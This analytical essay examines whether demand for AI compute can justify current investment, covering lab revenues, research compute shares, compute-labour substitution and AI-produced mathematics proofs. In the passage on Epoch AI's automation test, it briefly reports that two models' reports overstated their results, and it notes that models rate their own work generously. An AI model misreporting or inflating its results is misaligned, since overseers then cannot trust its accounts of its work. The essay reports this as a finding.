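Investment becomes a bubble when it depends on revenue expectations that turn out to be far too high. The valuations of OpenAI and Anthropic depend on expectations of rapid growth. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) reports that OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, about 31 times its annualized third-quarter revenue, and that Anthropic was aiming for $1.4 trillion, about 21 times its revenue.

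The case for a bubble is that growth is slowing just as the largest bills are coming due. Anthropic's revenue grew by 144% in the second quarter and 47% in the third. The increase also shrank in dollars, from $6.9 billion to $5.4 billion. Williams thinks demand for Anthropic's products may be nearing saturation. According to Ramp, American businesses paid 41% less per token in September than at the peak in March. Kharazian, Ramp's chief economist, argues that tokens are becoming a commodity, which buyers choose mainly by price. If so, developers would have to pass most of their efficiency gains on to customers and would struggle to earn the margins they need to meet their commitments.

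However, slower growth at Anthropic does not prove that demand is running out. Anthropic was short of computing capacity and rationed its customers. It also attributed its operating loss mainly to capacity on short contracts, which cost much more than its long-term capacity. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) puts that spending at $5 billion, so even a modest saving from cheaper capacity would have returned Anthropic to profit. Price cuts and discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, far less than greater use added. Meanwhile, OpenAI's revenue was growing faster than its losses, although some of its revenue growth probably came from taking customers from rivals.

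How soon revenue reaches the $630 billion a year needed for the 2026 and 2027 investments depends largely on how long rapid growth lasts. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue rose by 47% in the third quarter. At that rate, their revenue alone would reach $630 billion a year by the end of 2027. If growth slowed to 15% a quarter, still exceptional for companies of this size, it would take until late 2029. By then the chips bought in 2026 would be at least halfway through their expected life, and the years when they could earn the most would be over.

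Current use is good evidence that customers will keep buying AI, but not that their spending will rise fast enough to cover investment on this scale. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft could survive a delay of two or three years in that growth because they have other profitable businesses. Neoclouds are much more exposed, and Morgan Stanley has warned that up to $300 billion of bonds that finance them could be vulnerable if token prices fall.

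## AI research as a user of compute

AI labs spend much of their money on compute for research, which brings in no revenue until it produces a model people will pay for. At the end of 2025, research and training at OpenAI and Anthropic used roughly a tenth of the world's running AI chips. This estimate assumes that the two labs divided their chips that December in the same proportions as their spending over the year. People who expect demand for compute to keep growing often point to research because it has no natural end. But research also needs people and ideas, and no lab can quadruple its staff every year, as OpenAI has done with its computing power.

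### What labs spend research compute on

Before a lab commits to a large training run, its researchers try ideas on small models and repeat the promising ones at larger sizes, because a change that improves a small model may not help a large one. They use existing models to write practice problems and worked answers, known as synthetic data, for the next model. They also train some models that the lab never releases. They test each version, and testing an agent can take millions of tokens per task. Agents that do research use compute both for their own reasoning and for the experiments they start.

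The final training run, which produces the model that customers use, is a small part of research and development compute. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on this compute in 2024, but only about $500 million of it on the final runs of released models. Most of the $500 million went to GPT-4.5. Epoch AI estimated that its final run used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip per hour. The middle of those ranges gives a cost of roughly $400 million.

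The totals come from documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so they include projections for the last months of the year. In those documents, OpenAI spread the cost of research compute over several years and counted $1 billion of it in 2024. Epoch AI assumed the cost was spread over two years, which makes the full cost $2 billion.

Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, published similar figures when they went public in January 2026. Denain and Wu (2026) compared them with OpenAI's in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*. Final runs took 9.6% of research and development compute spending at OpenAI, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. A company that follows the leaders should need fewer experiments, because it can learn from others which ideas work, so final runs should take a larger share of its spending. MiniMax's share fits that theory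 but Z.ai's does not, and without its video models MiniMax's share would be about the same as Z.ai's. Chips sit idle more often during experiments than during final runs, so final runs probably account for a larger share of the actual calculations than of the spending.

| Lab | Period | Research and development compute | Inference compute | Research share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5.0 billion | $1.8 billion | 74% |
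| OpenAI | 2025 | about $8 billion | about $8 billion | about 50% |
| Anthropic | 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |
| MiniMax | January–September 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% |
| Z.ai | January–June 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% |

Epoch AI took the Anthropic figures from press reports, so they are less certain than those for the two listed companies. OpenAI's research share fell as it gained customers, but its research budget still grew by more than half. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, according to Epoch AI. If half of that went to research, research would get $25 billion, five times as much as in 2024. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in all of 2023, according to *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, and now spends more than 20 times that in a quarter.

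Competition explains some of this growth. Mowshowitz (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026) interprets Anthropic's stock-market filing as a plan to use AI to improve AI, and a warning that the company will lose to its competitors if it fails.

### Whether compute can replace researchers

Two inputs are complements if each is of little use without the other, like lorries and drivers. They are substitutes if more of one can make up for less of the other, like lorries and freight trains. In AI research, researchers and compute are partly both. A researcher who thinks carefully may save compute by designing one good experiment in place of ten poor ones. But someone eventually has to test whether the idea works at full scale, and that takes a large run however clever the researcher is.

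Economists describe such cases with a constant-elasticity-of-substitution production function, a formula for how much output two inputs produce together. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, apply it to AI labs:

*F = (γ · K^ρ + (1 − γ) · L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ*

*F* is the effective amount of research effort, *K* is research compute and *L* is labour by people or AI. The weight *γ* sets how much compute matters relative to labour. The elasticity of substitution, *σ*, measures how easily one can replace the other. The inputs are complements if *σ* is below one and substitutes if it is above one. If *σ* is exactly one, the formula becomes *K^γ · L^(1−γ)*.

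If both inputs have equal weight and *σ* is 0.5, then *ρ* is −1 and the formula simplifies to 2*KL* ÷ (*K* + *L*). One unit of each input produces one unit of research effort. If compute stays at one unit, ten units of labour produce 20 ÷ 11, or 1.82, units of research effort, and a hundred produce 1.98. No amount of labour can raise the total to two. Because the weights are equal, the same ceiling applies if compute grows and labour stays at one unit.

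| Elasticity of substitution | Effort with 10 times one input | Effort with 100 times one input | Ceiling | Value of an extra unit of compute after a tenfold rise in compute alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 | 3% of its earlier value |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | none | 32% |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | none | 66% |

The last column matters most for whether labs can make worthwhile use of more chips. At fourfold growth a year, a lab's compute rises tenfold in about 20 months, while the hardware cost of a unit of compute falls by about 35%. If the last unit was only just worth buying at the start and the research staff stayed the same, an extra unit after those 20 months would clearly not be worth buying with an elasticity of 0.5 or one, but would still roughly cover its cost with an elasticity of two. This assumes that a unit of research effort keeps the same value. That value might rise if better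 models reach much larger markets.

Labs can avoid the ceiling by using compute to supply labour. If agents could do everything researchers do, a lab with ten times the compute could run ten times as many agents and ten times as many experiments. The formula then gives ten times the research effort, whatever the elasticity.

Research tasks that still need people become the bottleneck. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as a collection of complementary tasks, in which the share that only people can do shrinks as AI improves. The model also accounts for duplicated work across parallel projects, so doubling research effort less than doubles the rate of progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) adds that the marginal value of compute for running research agents falls if that compute grows much faster than the human workforce.

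Most of the literature examines the opposite question, whether AI labour could speed up progress with a fixed stock of chips. In a "software intelligence explosion", AI systems would improve the software behind AI, the improved systems would do better research, and progress would accelerate without new hardware. Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* argues that this could happen, because AI software has probably improved faster than the research effort needed for those improvements has grown. It accepts that limits on experiments and months-long training runs would slow the process. Whitfill and Wu show that an elasticity below one makes such an explosion implausible, because it could then occur only if each improvement made the next so much easier to find that progress would accelerate even with a constant human workforce.

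The same low elasticity would benefit chip owners, because compute becomes more valuable when labour is plentiful and cannot easily replace it. In the example, ten times as much labour makes an extra unit of compute 3.3 times as productive if the elasticity is 0.5, compared with 2.1 times if it is two. Evidence against runaway progress on fixed hardware is therefore also evidence that cheap AI researchers would increase demand for hardware.

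### Two estimates that disagree

Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. A lab should use more compute per employee when wages rise relative to the price of compute, and the increase should be larger the more easily compute can replace people. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute and compute per employee rises by 2%, the elasticity is about two.

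In the first version of the model, which measures compute in calculations, the estimated elasticity of substitution between compute and labor is 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages, and labs used far more of it per employee, as firms do when compute and labor are substitutes.

The second version counts experiments near the size of the largest models. If compute and the size of the largest models both grow a thousandfold, the number of these experiments that can be run stays the same. This version gives an elasticity of −0.10 (standard error 0.18). The model does not allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without more large experiments. The price of calculations fell, but the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than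 wages.

The data are too limited to show which version is right. They consist of only 27 observations, each covering one lab in one year, and much of the wage data comes from job advertisements and salary websites. Whitfill and Wu also had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute for every lab in every year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. That assumption fixes the number of near-frontier experiments in advance, and they acknowledge that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. In Denain and Wu's later figures for OpenAI, all other research and development cost about nine times as much as final runs. If the ratio had always been nine, the error would cancel out in the regression, but a ratio that changed over the years would bias both estimates.

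The first estimate is also sensitive to how compute prices are calculated. A different method lowers it from 2.58 to 0.89, which makes the inputs weak complements. In practice, this differs little from an elasticity of one. With equal weights, an elasticity of 0.89 puts the ceiling at more than 300 times the starting level, too high to affect a lab for years.

### The slow corporations

With so little data, some people have turned to thought experiments. In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland compare three imaginary companies with the same total compute but different amounts of time and labour. An ordinary future lab has 10 million H100s for a year. A slow corporation has 500 million H100s for only a week, and fewer researchers. An automated corporation has only 200,000 H100s, but it has them for 50 years and has far more researchers. The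 automated corporation represents a lab whose AI researchers think 50 times as fast as people, so the chips seem 50 times as slow to them.

All three companies have about 10 million H100-years of compute. Most people expect the slow corporation to make much less progress than the ordinary lab, because a week leaves no time to learn from one experiment before designing the next. Greenblatt and Lifland argue that anyone who believes this should also expect the automated corporation to make correspondingly more progress than the ordinary lab.

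The production function shows where this inference can fail. With an elasticity of 0.5 and equal weights, cutting labour to a tenth reduces research effort by a factor of 5.5, but raising labour tenfold increases effort by a factor of only 1.8. It is therefore consistent to think that the slow corporation would be crippled and the automated one would gain little. The two factors are equal only when the elasticity is one.

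Supporters reply that it would be a strange coincidence if today's mix of people and chips were the point at which neither input holds back the other. Research compute has grown by a factor of more than 10 million since AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, and extra compute has kept helping. A commenter on *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D* (2025) objected that the bottleneck is the number of near-frontier experiments, which did not grow over those years. The commenter argued that more compute would probably have stopped helping if nobody had been allowed to run anything larger than AlexNet. The same disagreement separates Whitfill and Wu's two estimates.

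Other readers thought the slow corporation was not a fair counterpart to the automated one. Its methods would be designed for a world with more time per chip, and 50 times as many chips cannot finish a training run 50 times as fast, because the chips must keep exchanging results. The automated corporation would face neither problem, and its researchers would have decades to adapt their methods to scarce compute. These objections weaken the comparison in both directions, and how much it still shows depends on how much researchers can learn from small experiments.

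### What researchers and research agents have found

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, surveyed more than 400 AI researchers for a 2023 report, and they named talent as a tighter constraint on their work than compute. The survey describes the field as a whole, in which most researchers do not train the largest models, and it predates the recent growth in labs' budgets. If talent was the tighter limit, more chips alone would have added little, but agents that can do some of a researcher's work would have made those chips more useful.

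More recently, Owen (2024) interviewed researchers for *Automation of AI R&D* about which parts of that work AI could take over. They thought engineering would be easier to automate than coming up with ideas, and they expected AI to help first with coding. Most believed that an AI able to solve the engineering tests of the time would speed up AI research significantly.

Tests from 2026 support their ranking. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a benchmark in which a model must reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and could solve nearly all of the benchmark fifteen months later. Agents are well suited to this task because the right answer already exists.

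Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, removed that advantage. They gave agents six days and thousands of dollars of compute to work on the central questions of two unpublished papers, then asked the papers' authors to grade the results. The agents did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the questions, and the authors rejected both pieces of work. Two papers are a very small sample, but the test is closer to what labs need than most benchmarks, which, as *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* points out, consist of narrow tasks with easily verified results.

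In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* reported a test with a measurable goal. Models had to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both models' reports overstated their results. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the method and still did not fully solve the task. The agents in both studies had enough compute to run many experiments, but they chose experiments and interpreted results poorly, so a larger budget might mostly have led to more poor experiments.

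AI does much more inside the labs, where people direct the agents. According to Anthropic's stock-market filing, its model Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code in September. That month, the company also estimated that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate is based on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and models tend to rate their own work generously, so the increase is more informative than the 26% figure itself.

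Even if the 26% figure were reliable, it would imply only a modest acceleration. If Claude did that share of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would take 74% as long, making it 1.35 times as fast. If Claude did 90%, research would be ten times as fast. The work left to people limits the speedup, an effect engineers call Amdahl's law. Anthropic has already seen this happen, with human review becoming the constraint as Claude wrote more code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

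For now, agents probably increase demand for experimental compute more than they reduce it. A researcher who used to spend a week coding an experiment can hand the coding to an agent and run several experiments in that time, which uses more compute. How much progress the extra experiments bring depends on whether the researcher still has good ideas to test. If agents become good at choosing experiments, labs will be less limited by their number of researchers and able to make good use of far more compute.

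### Whether training still needs ever larger machines

In pretraining, all the chips work on the same model and have to combine their adjustments to its weights before they move on to the next batch. This requires fast connections between them, so labs have wanted as many chips as possible in one place. Amazon's Indiana campus, built for Anthropic, held about 700,000 of Amazon's own chips at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. That is equivalent to about 470,000 H100s, or 40% of the compute Anthropic was using.

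Other research depends less on having many chips in one place. Small experiments can run in separate data centres. Generating synthetic data and doing reinforcement learning consist largely of inference, and machines can generate text or attempt problems independently, then send the results to the chips that update the model. DeepMind divided the work this way to train AlphaZero.

For a time, the largest final runs shrank. OpenAI used less compute for the final run of GPT-5 in 2025 than for that of GPT-4.5, although its total research and development compute was growing. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* explained that OpenAI had found better returns in the stages after pretraining but had no time to scale those stages up before release. It predicted that final runs would grow again once OpenAI learned how to scale them up. They did with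 GPT-6 Astra, whose final run is the largest so far.

Doing that run's estimated 9.4 × 10²⁶ calculations in 120 days would take about 300,000 H100s running at 30% of their rated speed, or about 600,000 at 15%. Denain and Wu consider speeds in this range plausible for pretraining, while reinforcement learning usually runs slower. Even 600,000 H100s would be only about a third of the compute OpenAI was using at the end of 2025, and OpenAI has expanded since then.

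Labs still want larger machines for final training runs, but these runs account for a small part of their demand for compute. If final runs take a tenth of research compute and research takes half of a lab's total, final runs use about 5% of the lab's compute over a year. A limit on the size of a single site would leave most of the other 95% unaffected at first. It could still make that compute less valuable, because labs run many small experiments to decide how to train a larger model, and they would have less reason to run them if they could not build that model.

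## Large projects already completed

In the second half of 2026, AI agents finished several large projects in mathematics, software and biology. Experts had expected some of the results to take years or decades. For one project, Anthropic published the number of tokens its agents used, so readers can estimate how much compute the same method would need for a whole field.

### Checking proofs that people had already found

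Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ* when *n* is a whole number greater than two. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. It was 129 pages long and took months to check. Anthropic wanted to translate a simplified version of the proof into Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. A group led by Kevin Buzzard at Imperial College London had started the same task in 2024 and expected it to take years.

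Dozens of Claude agents finished formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean in 11 days in August 2026. Anthropic reports that the agents ran on an internal model roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1, used about six billion output tokens, and wrote 13 million lines of Lean. People gave them very little direction. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, people sometimes commented on priorities but wrote no mathematics, and no Lean beyond the one-line statement of the theorem.

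Coordination was the main difficulty. In the first attempts, the agents lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after Anthropic switched to Prove2Me, a platform that keeps a shared map of which statements depend on which others. An agent could pick a statement from the map, prove it and leave the result for the rest to use. Other agents usually checked whether a statement was true before anyone tried to prove it, which caught several false ones early. On the morning of the fifth day, the agents' shared plan still allowed one to three weeks to complete one major component, but they finished it that evening.

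The proof was also hard for outsiders to check. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, describes an attempt to run the check on a personal computer, which quickly ran out of memory. Anthropic had to lend a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

Nobody had seriously doubted the theorem, so the value of the code depends on whether mathematicians can use it for something else. According to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, Buzzard praised the achievement but said it tells us nothing about mathematics, and he is continuing his own version. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) judge in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* that Anthropic's code probably has little lasting value. They describe a similar case from February, when the company Math, Inc. produced AI-written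 proofs of results about packing spheres. The mathematicians already working on the problem found that cleaning up the code was more trouble than replacing it, and threw it away.

The classification of finite simple groups lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Its original proof runs to about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians, so hardly anyone could hope to check it all by hand. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that the company's engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of agents for 24 days and produced 43.1 million lines of Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. The work exposed 34 noteworthy departures from the published record and many minor errors, and led to a new result in group theory. The most serious problem was in a published argument for one component, the Unbalanced Group Theorem.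 The Lean proof avoids the problem by using a different argument.

People were more involved in formalizing the classification of finite simple groups than in the Fermat project. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues list 31 contributors in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* and say the agents started from a blueprint the team had given them.

Lean confirms that a proof establishes the statement in the code, but a person still has to confirm that the code states the intended theorem. For example, Xena gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false because it allows zeros, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. An expert can spot that mistake in a moment, but the definitions behind the statement of the classification fill about 5,600 lines. As of mid-November, Xena reported no known claim that anyone had carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the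 26 exceptional cases. The best evidence that they are right is that the agents managed to prove the theorem with them.

### Proving new theorems

In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven problems for which a foundation had offered prizes of $1 million each in 2000. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down in finite time. The company ran 10,000 agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math’s ‘Millennium Problems’* (2026). They found the proof in 88 hours, and a second model took another 17 to write and check it in Lean. If all 10,000 ran the whole time, they did as much work as one agent would do in about a century. ClawBeat's *OpenAI's secret model settles a $1M math problem* (2026) reports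 that OpenAI put the cost of the compute in the millions of dollars, which is more than the prize.

A month later OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers at once. More compute had produced results faster than people could read them. Three papers have since been retracted because of a sign error, and none of those had Lean code. About 290 results did, but by Xena's count the code for around 38 of them does not state the paper's main theorem. For example, one paper claims to prove an algebra conjecture open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a consequence of part of the argument. Avigad and colleagues found some of the mathematics astonishing but most of the explanations impenetrable.

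In the same week OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, along with a Lean version. The result implies that for many optimisation problems, doing even slightly better than the standard approximate methods is NP-hard, so almost certainly no fast method can always do better. Computer scientist Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) reports that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof uses a completely new construction. The practical benefit is mostly that researchers can stop looking for such fast methods, which is useful but hard to charge for.

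The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, limits how far the number of primes below a given size can differ from a simple estimate. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it with Claude in November 2026 and released 17.4 million lines of Lean code. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that independent mathematicians confirmed the proof a day later with several checking programs.

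Alpöge contributed much more than the people who supervised the Fermat agents. In a note quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he says that he chose to combine two ideas from a simplified setting and found the right place to apply them, after which "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line." The note's timeline covers about six weeks, beginning with a related result that OpenAI announced on 6 October. Marcus (2026) argues in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude* that current AI could not have found the proof without such an expert. If Marcus is right, the number of mathematicians able to guide such work limits how much compute it can use. Grey Enlightenment's *You couldn't have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026) notes that Alpöge has not disclosed how much of Anthropic's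 computing power the proof took.

The proof's fame is a poor guide to how much it adds. An earlier AI result had already narrowed the region where the Riemann Hypothesis could fail, and Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, writes that this result had most of a full proof's implications for number theory. Mathematicians had also assumed for decades that the hypothesis was true. They mostly hope the proof contains new ideas that apply to other problems, and Aaronson expects them to need years to extract and explain these ideas.

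### Software and proteins

Proofs about software have more immediate users. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with a partner, Theorem, in which Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. In some cases, Claude first had to patch bugs that made the property false. Such work used to be so slow that verifying seL4, a small operating-system kernel, took 20 person-years.

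The proofs establish much narrower properties than overall security. One set covers single-threaded test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips, and shows that they cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. It does not cover larger inputs or show whether the library returns the right answers. Stronger guarantees would take more compute, and someone would also have to decide and write down what each library is supposed to do.

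OpenAI's protein designs had to be tested in a laboratory, which is a slower kind of check. In November 2026 its *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported that general-purpose models had designed proteins meant to attach to chosen targets, with specialised biology models helping to supply sequences and choose candidates. The tests found evidence of binding for all five targets. About 11% of the designs bound, according to UA.News' *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets* (2026).

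At an 11% success rate, a laboratory has to make and test about nine designs for each one that binds. If the designs succeed independently, testing 20 gives a 90% chance of at least one success. A thousand times as much compute could produce a thousand times as many designs, but the laboratory would still test only as many as it had staff and equipment for. The extra compute would be useful only if it improved the choice of candidates. If the share that bound rose to 50%, for instance, tests per success would fall from nine to two. Binding is also only an early step towards a drug, and the later steps involve animals and patients.

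### From one proof to all of mathematics

The Fermat project has the clearest published figure for compute, at six billion output tokens. At Claude Opus 4.7's prices, those tokens and the input they needed would cost about $360,000, far less than the salaries of a team working for several years.

The Fermat project also used a tiny share of the world's computing capacity. With inputs of 128,000 tokens, the newest Nvidia systems sold by the end of 2025 could together produce about 500 million Kimi K2.6 output tokens a second. If each token from Anthropic's model takes four times as much compute, the ratio Epoch AI's figures suggest for GPT-5.5, the same chips could produce 125 million of its tokens a second. The whole project would then occupy them for 48 seconds.

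The calculation can be extended to all published mathematics as follows.

1. Six billion tokens for 13 million lines is about 460 output tokens per line of Lean.
2. The classification needed about 2,900 lines per page of the original proof. Axiom has also translated the Stacks Project, a reference work on algebraic geometry, and Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* gives figures of some 16 million lines for about 7,500 pages, or 2,100 per page. A middle value is 2,500.
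3. Assume that mathematicians have published 4 million papers with an average of 20 pages, or 80 million pages in all. This is a round guess rather than a count.
4. Multiplying these figures gives 200 billion lines of Lean and 92 trillion output tokens.
5. At 125 million tokens a second, the chips could produce about 3,900 trillion tokens in a year, so the project would take 2.3% of a year's capacity.

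The low case in the table assumes shorter inputs of 25,000 tokens, which let the same chips produce 12 times as many tokens. The high case assumes ten times as many tokens per line, to allow for failed attempts, unclear papers and published errors that agents would have to repair.

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published papers | 3 million | 4 million | 5 million |
| Pages per paper | 15 | 20 | 25 |
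| Lines of Lean per page | 2,100 | 2,500 | 2,900 |
| Output tokens per line | 460 | 460 | 4,600 |
| Total output tokens | 43 trillion | 92 trillion | 1,670 trillion |
| Yearly capacity in output tokens | 47,000 trillion | 3,900 trillion | 3,900 trillion |
| Share of a year's capacity | 0.1% | 2.3% | 42% |

All three cases use Epoch AI's capacity estimate, which simplifies by counting only the newest Nvidia chips and treating all of them as available for inference. The compute per token is also uncertain. If it were ten times Kimi's instead of four times, each share would be two and a half times as large.

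The ratios from Axiom's projects are a better guide than the ratio from Wiles's paper, which gives a much higher estimate. The agents wrote about 100,000 lines for each page of that paper, because it relies on much earlier mathematics that nobody had yet translated. If every published page needed that many lines, the project would take 94% of a year's capacity. But agents working through the whole literature would have to translate the shared background only once.

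Even in the high case, translating all published mathematics is a one-time job. In the central estimate, it would take 2.3% of a year's inference capacity at the end-of-2025 level. If capacity grows 3.4-fold a year, that share would fall to 0.7% a year later and 0.2% the year after that. If mathematicians publish 130,000 papers a year, translating them would take less than 0.1% of the 2025 capacity. Using all of the 2025 capacity would take about 43 projects the size of all published mathematics every year, and using all of the capacity available a year later would take nearly 150.

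A goal can therefore be famous, difficult and valuable without using much compute. The proofs of Fermat's theorem and of the classification, together with the Lean code for the Riemann hypothesis, come to 73.5 million lines. At 460 tokens per line, the chips could have written them in about four and a half minutes. The search for the ideas behind the Riemann proof may have taken much more compute, but it would matter on this scale only if it took thousands of times as much. Such results are valuable enough to justify spending some compute on them, but their value is little evidence that similar goals could use all the capacity companies are building.

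The central estimate also comes to about $5.5 billion at Opus 4.7's prices, or $1,400 per paper. That could easily be worth paying for a result that many others build on, or one that might contain a serious mistake. But most papers have few readers, and a checked version of a paper that nobody reads would be worth almost nothing. Avigad and colleagues fear that spending millions of dollars on libraries that nobody uses would waste the money and discourage better work. They favour a carefully organised library that both researchers and AI agents can use to prove new results. Axiom presents its Stacks Project code as a step towards such a library, since other proofs can import its definitions and theorems.

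Checking the results might be harder than supplying the AI compute. The project would produce 15,000 times as much code as the Fermat project, and checking it would require enough ordinary processors and memory. If an expert spent half an hour comparing each paper's main theorem with the Lean version, 4 million papers would take 2 million hours, or about a year's work for a thousand people. Few mathematicians know Lean well enough to do this. Agents could compare the statements instead, but their mistakes could go unnoticed because Lean would accept a valid proof of the wrong statement.

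Discovering new theorems has no such endpoint, since each proof can suggest further questions. But at $5 million per major result, it would take more than 200 results a year to spend even 1% of what OpenAI's and Anthropic's customers now pay annually. Mathematics could supply that many open problems, but it is much less clear that so many are worth $5 million each, or that the price would stay that high. Agents needed only three personal Claude subscriptions to translate another well-known theorem, Vinogradov's result on sums of three primes, in three days.

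### Projects that nobody reports

Developers announce their successes and have little reason to publicise projects that used a lot of compute and failed. Willison's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that it ran its model on all the open Millennium Prize problems and a few others. Six Millennium Prize problems were open at the time, and OpenAI announced a solution to one. If the reported cost covers only that problem, and OpenAI spent as much on each of the other five, the success cost six times the reported amount.

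Public reports usually give the compute for a successful attempt but not the number of failed ones. This is less of a problem for the Fermat proof, because Anthropic mentions its failed first attempts, which supplied about 7% of the final proof's lines, excluding boilerplate. But its figure of six billion tokens appears to cover only the successful run.

The choice of problems also makes the record look better. Agents translating Fermat's theorem or the classification had a written proof to follow. Labs also prefer goals that a computer can check and that newspapers will cover, so their results are likely to be better than those of a typical research project. Most recorded failures come from independent tests, such as those in which agents made no substantial progress on unpublished AI research questions.

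A project's reported cost can also leave out what other people spent on related work. OpenAI started its run after hearing rumours that two of the Millennium problems had been solved. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had been working with Alpöge on related problems for almost a year, with heavy use of AI tools, and they had made a breakthrough two weeks earlier. Even a rumour of success helps a lab choose where to use its compute. Buckmaster also asked whether OpenAI had trained its model on the drafts that he and Alpöge had entered into its coding tool. By Buckmaster's account, quoted by Willison, OpenAI replied that the model did not look up user data, but the company did not answer the question about training.

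Unreported failures mean a field could use more compute than published figures suggest, but get less value from each unit. If only one attempt in five succeeded and each failure used as much compute as a success, translating all of mathematics would take about 12% of a year's capacity instead of 2.3%. The cost of translating each paper would rise from about $1,400 to $7,000, and many fewer papers would be worth translating.

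## Proposed uses for far more capacity

Finished projects have used only a tiny share of the world's computing capacity, so the case for building much more depends partly on larger projects that nobody has done yet. These proposals range from a thought experiment with a trillion times more compute to government programmes that are already making grants.

### Five projects for a trillion times more compute

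The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo posed the most extreme version of the question in 2021. *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* imagines that all computers became 12 orders of magnitude (OOMs) faster in 2016, with memory and bandwidth to match. Researchers then have five years to apply the ideas of the time. They can train a model with about 10³⁵ calculations, compared with the roughly 10²³ actually used for a leading model of that period, such as GPT-3.

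Kokotajlo sketches five projects with that budget. One of them, OmegaStar, would be a version of AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft, made ten million times larger, or about the size of a human brain. It would train on all 30,000 games in the online store Steam, in the hope that it would learn general skills instead of a separate method for each game. The games would take a tenth of the budget, and the rest could go to predicting text, images and video.

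Amp(GPT-7) begins with a language model that has 10¹⁷ weights, nearly a million times as many as GPT-3. Users write a library of functions for it, such as splitting a vague question into precise ones. The model combines these functions into "bureaucracies" that divide a task, do the parts and assemble the results. Developers run 50,000 bureaucracies, keep the best and repeat this for 50,000 generations. Kokotajlo's figures allow only a token or two for each function call, so the process would probably need far more computation than he estimates.

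Crystal Nights would simulate evolution, in case intelligence needs something that current designs lack. Ajeya Cotra, another forecaster, had estimated that repeating evolution would take 10⁴¹ calculations, a million times the computing budget. Kokotajlo suggests closing the gap by starting with large-brained animals and rewarding intelligence directly.

Skunkworks applies evolutionary search to engineering. NASA has flown antennas designed by a program that repeatedly varied their shapes and simulated the results. With a trillion times the compute, engineers could use a million times as much for each simulation and test a thousand variations of a design in each of a thousand generations.

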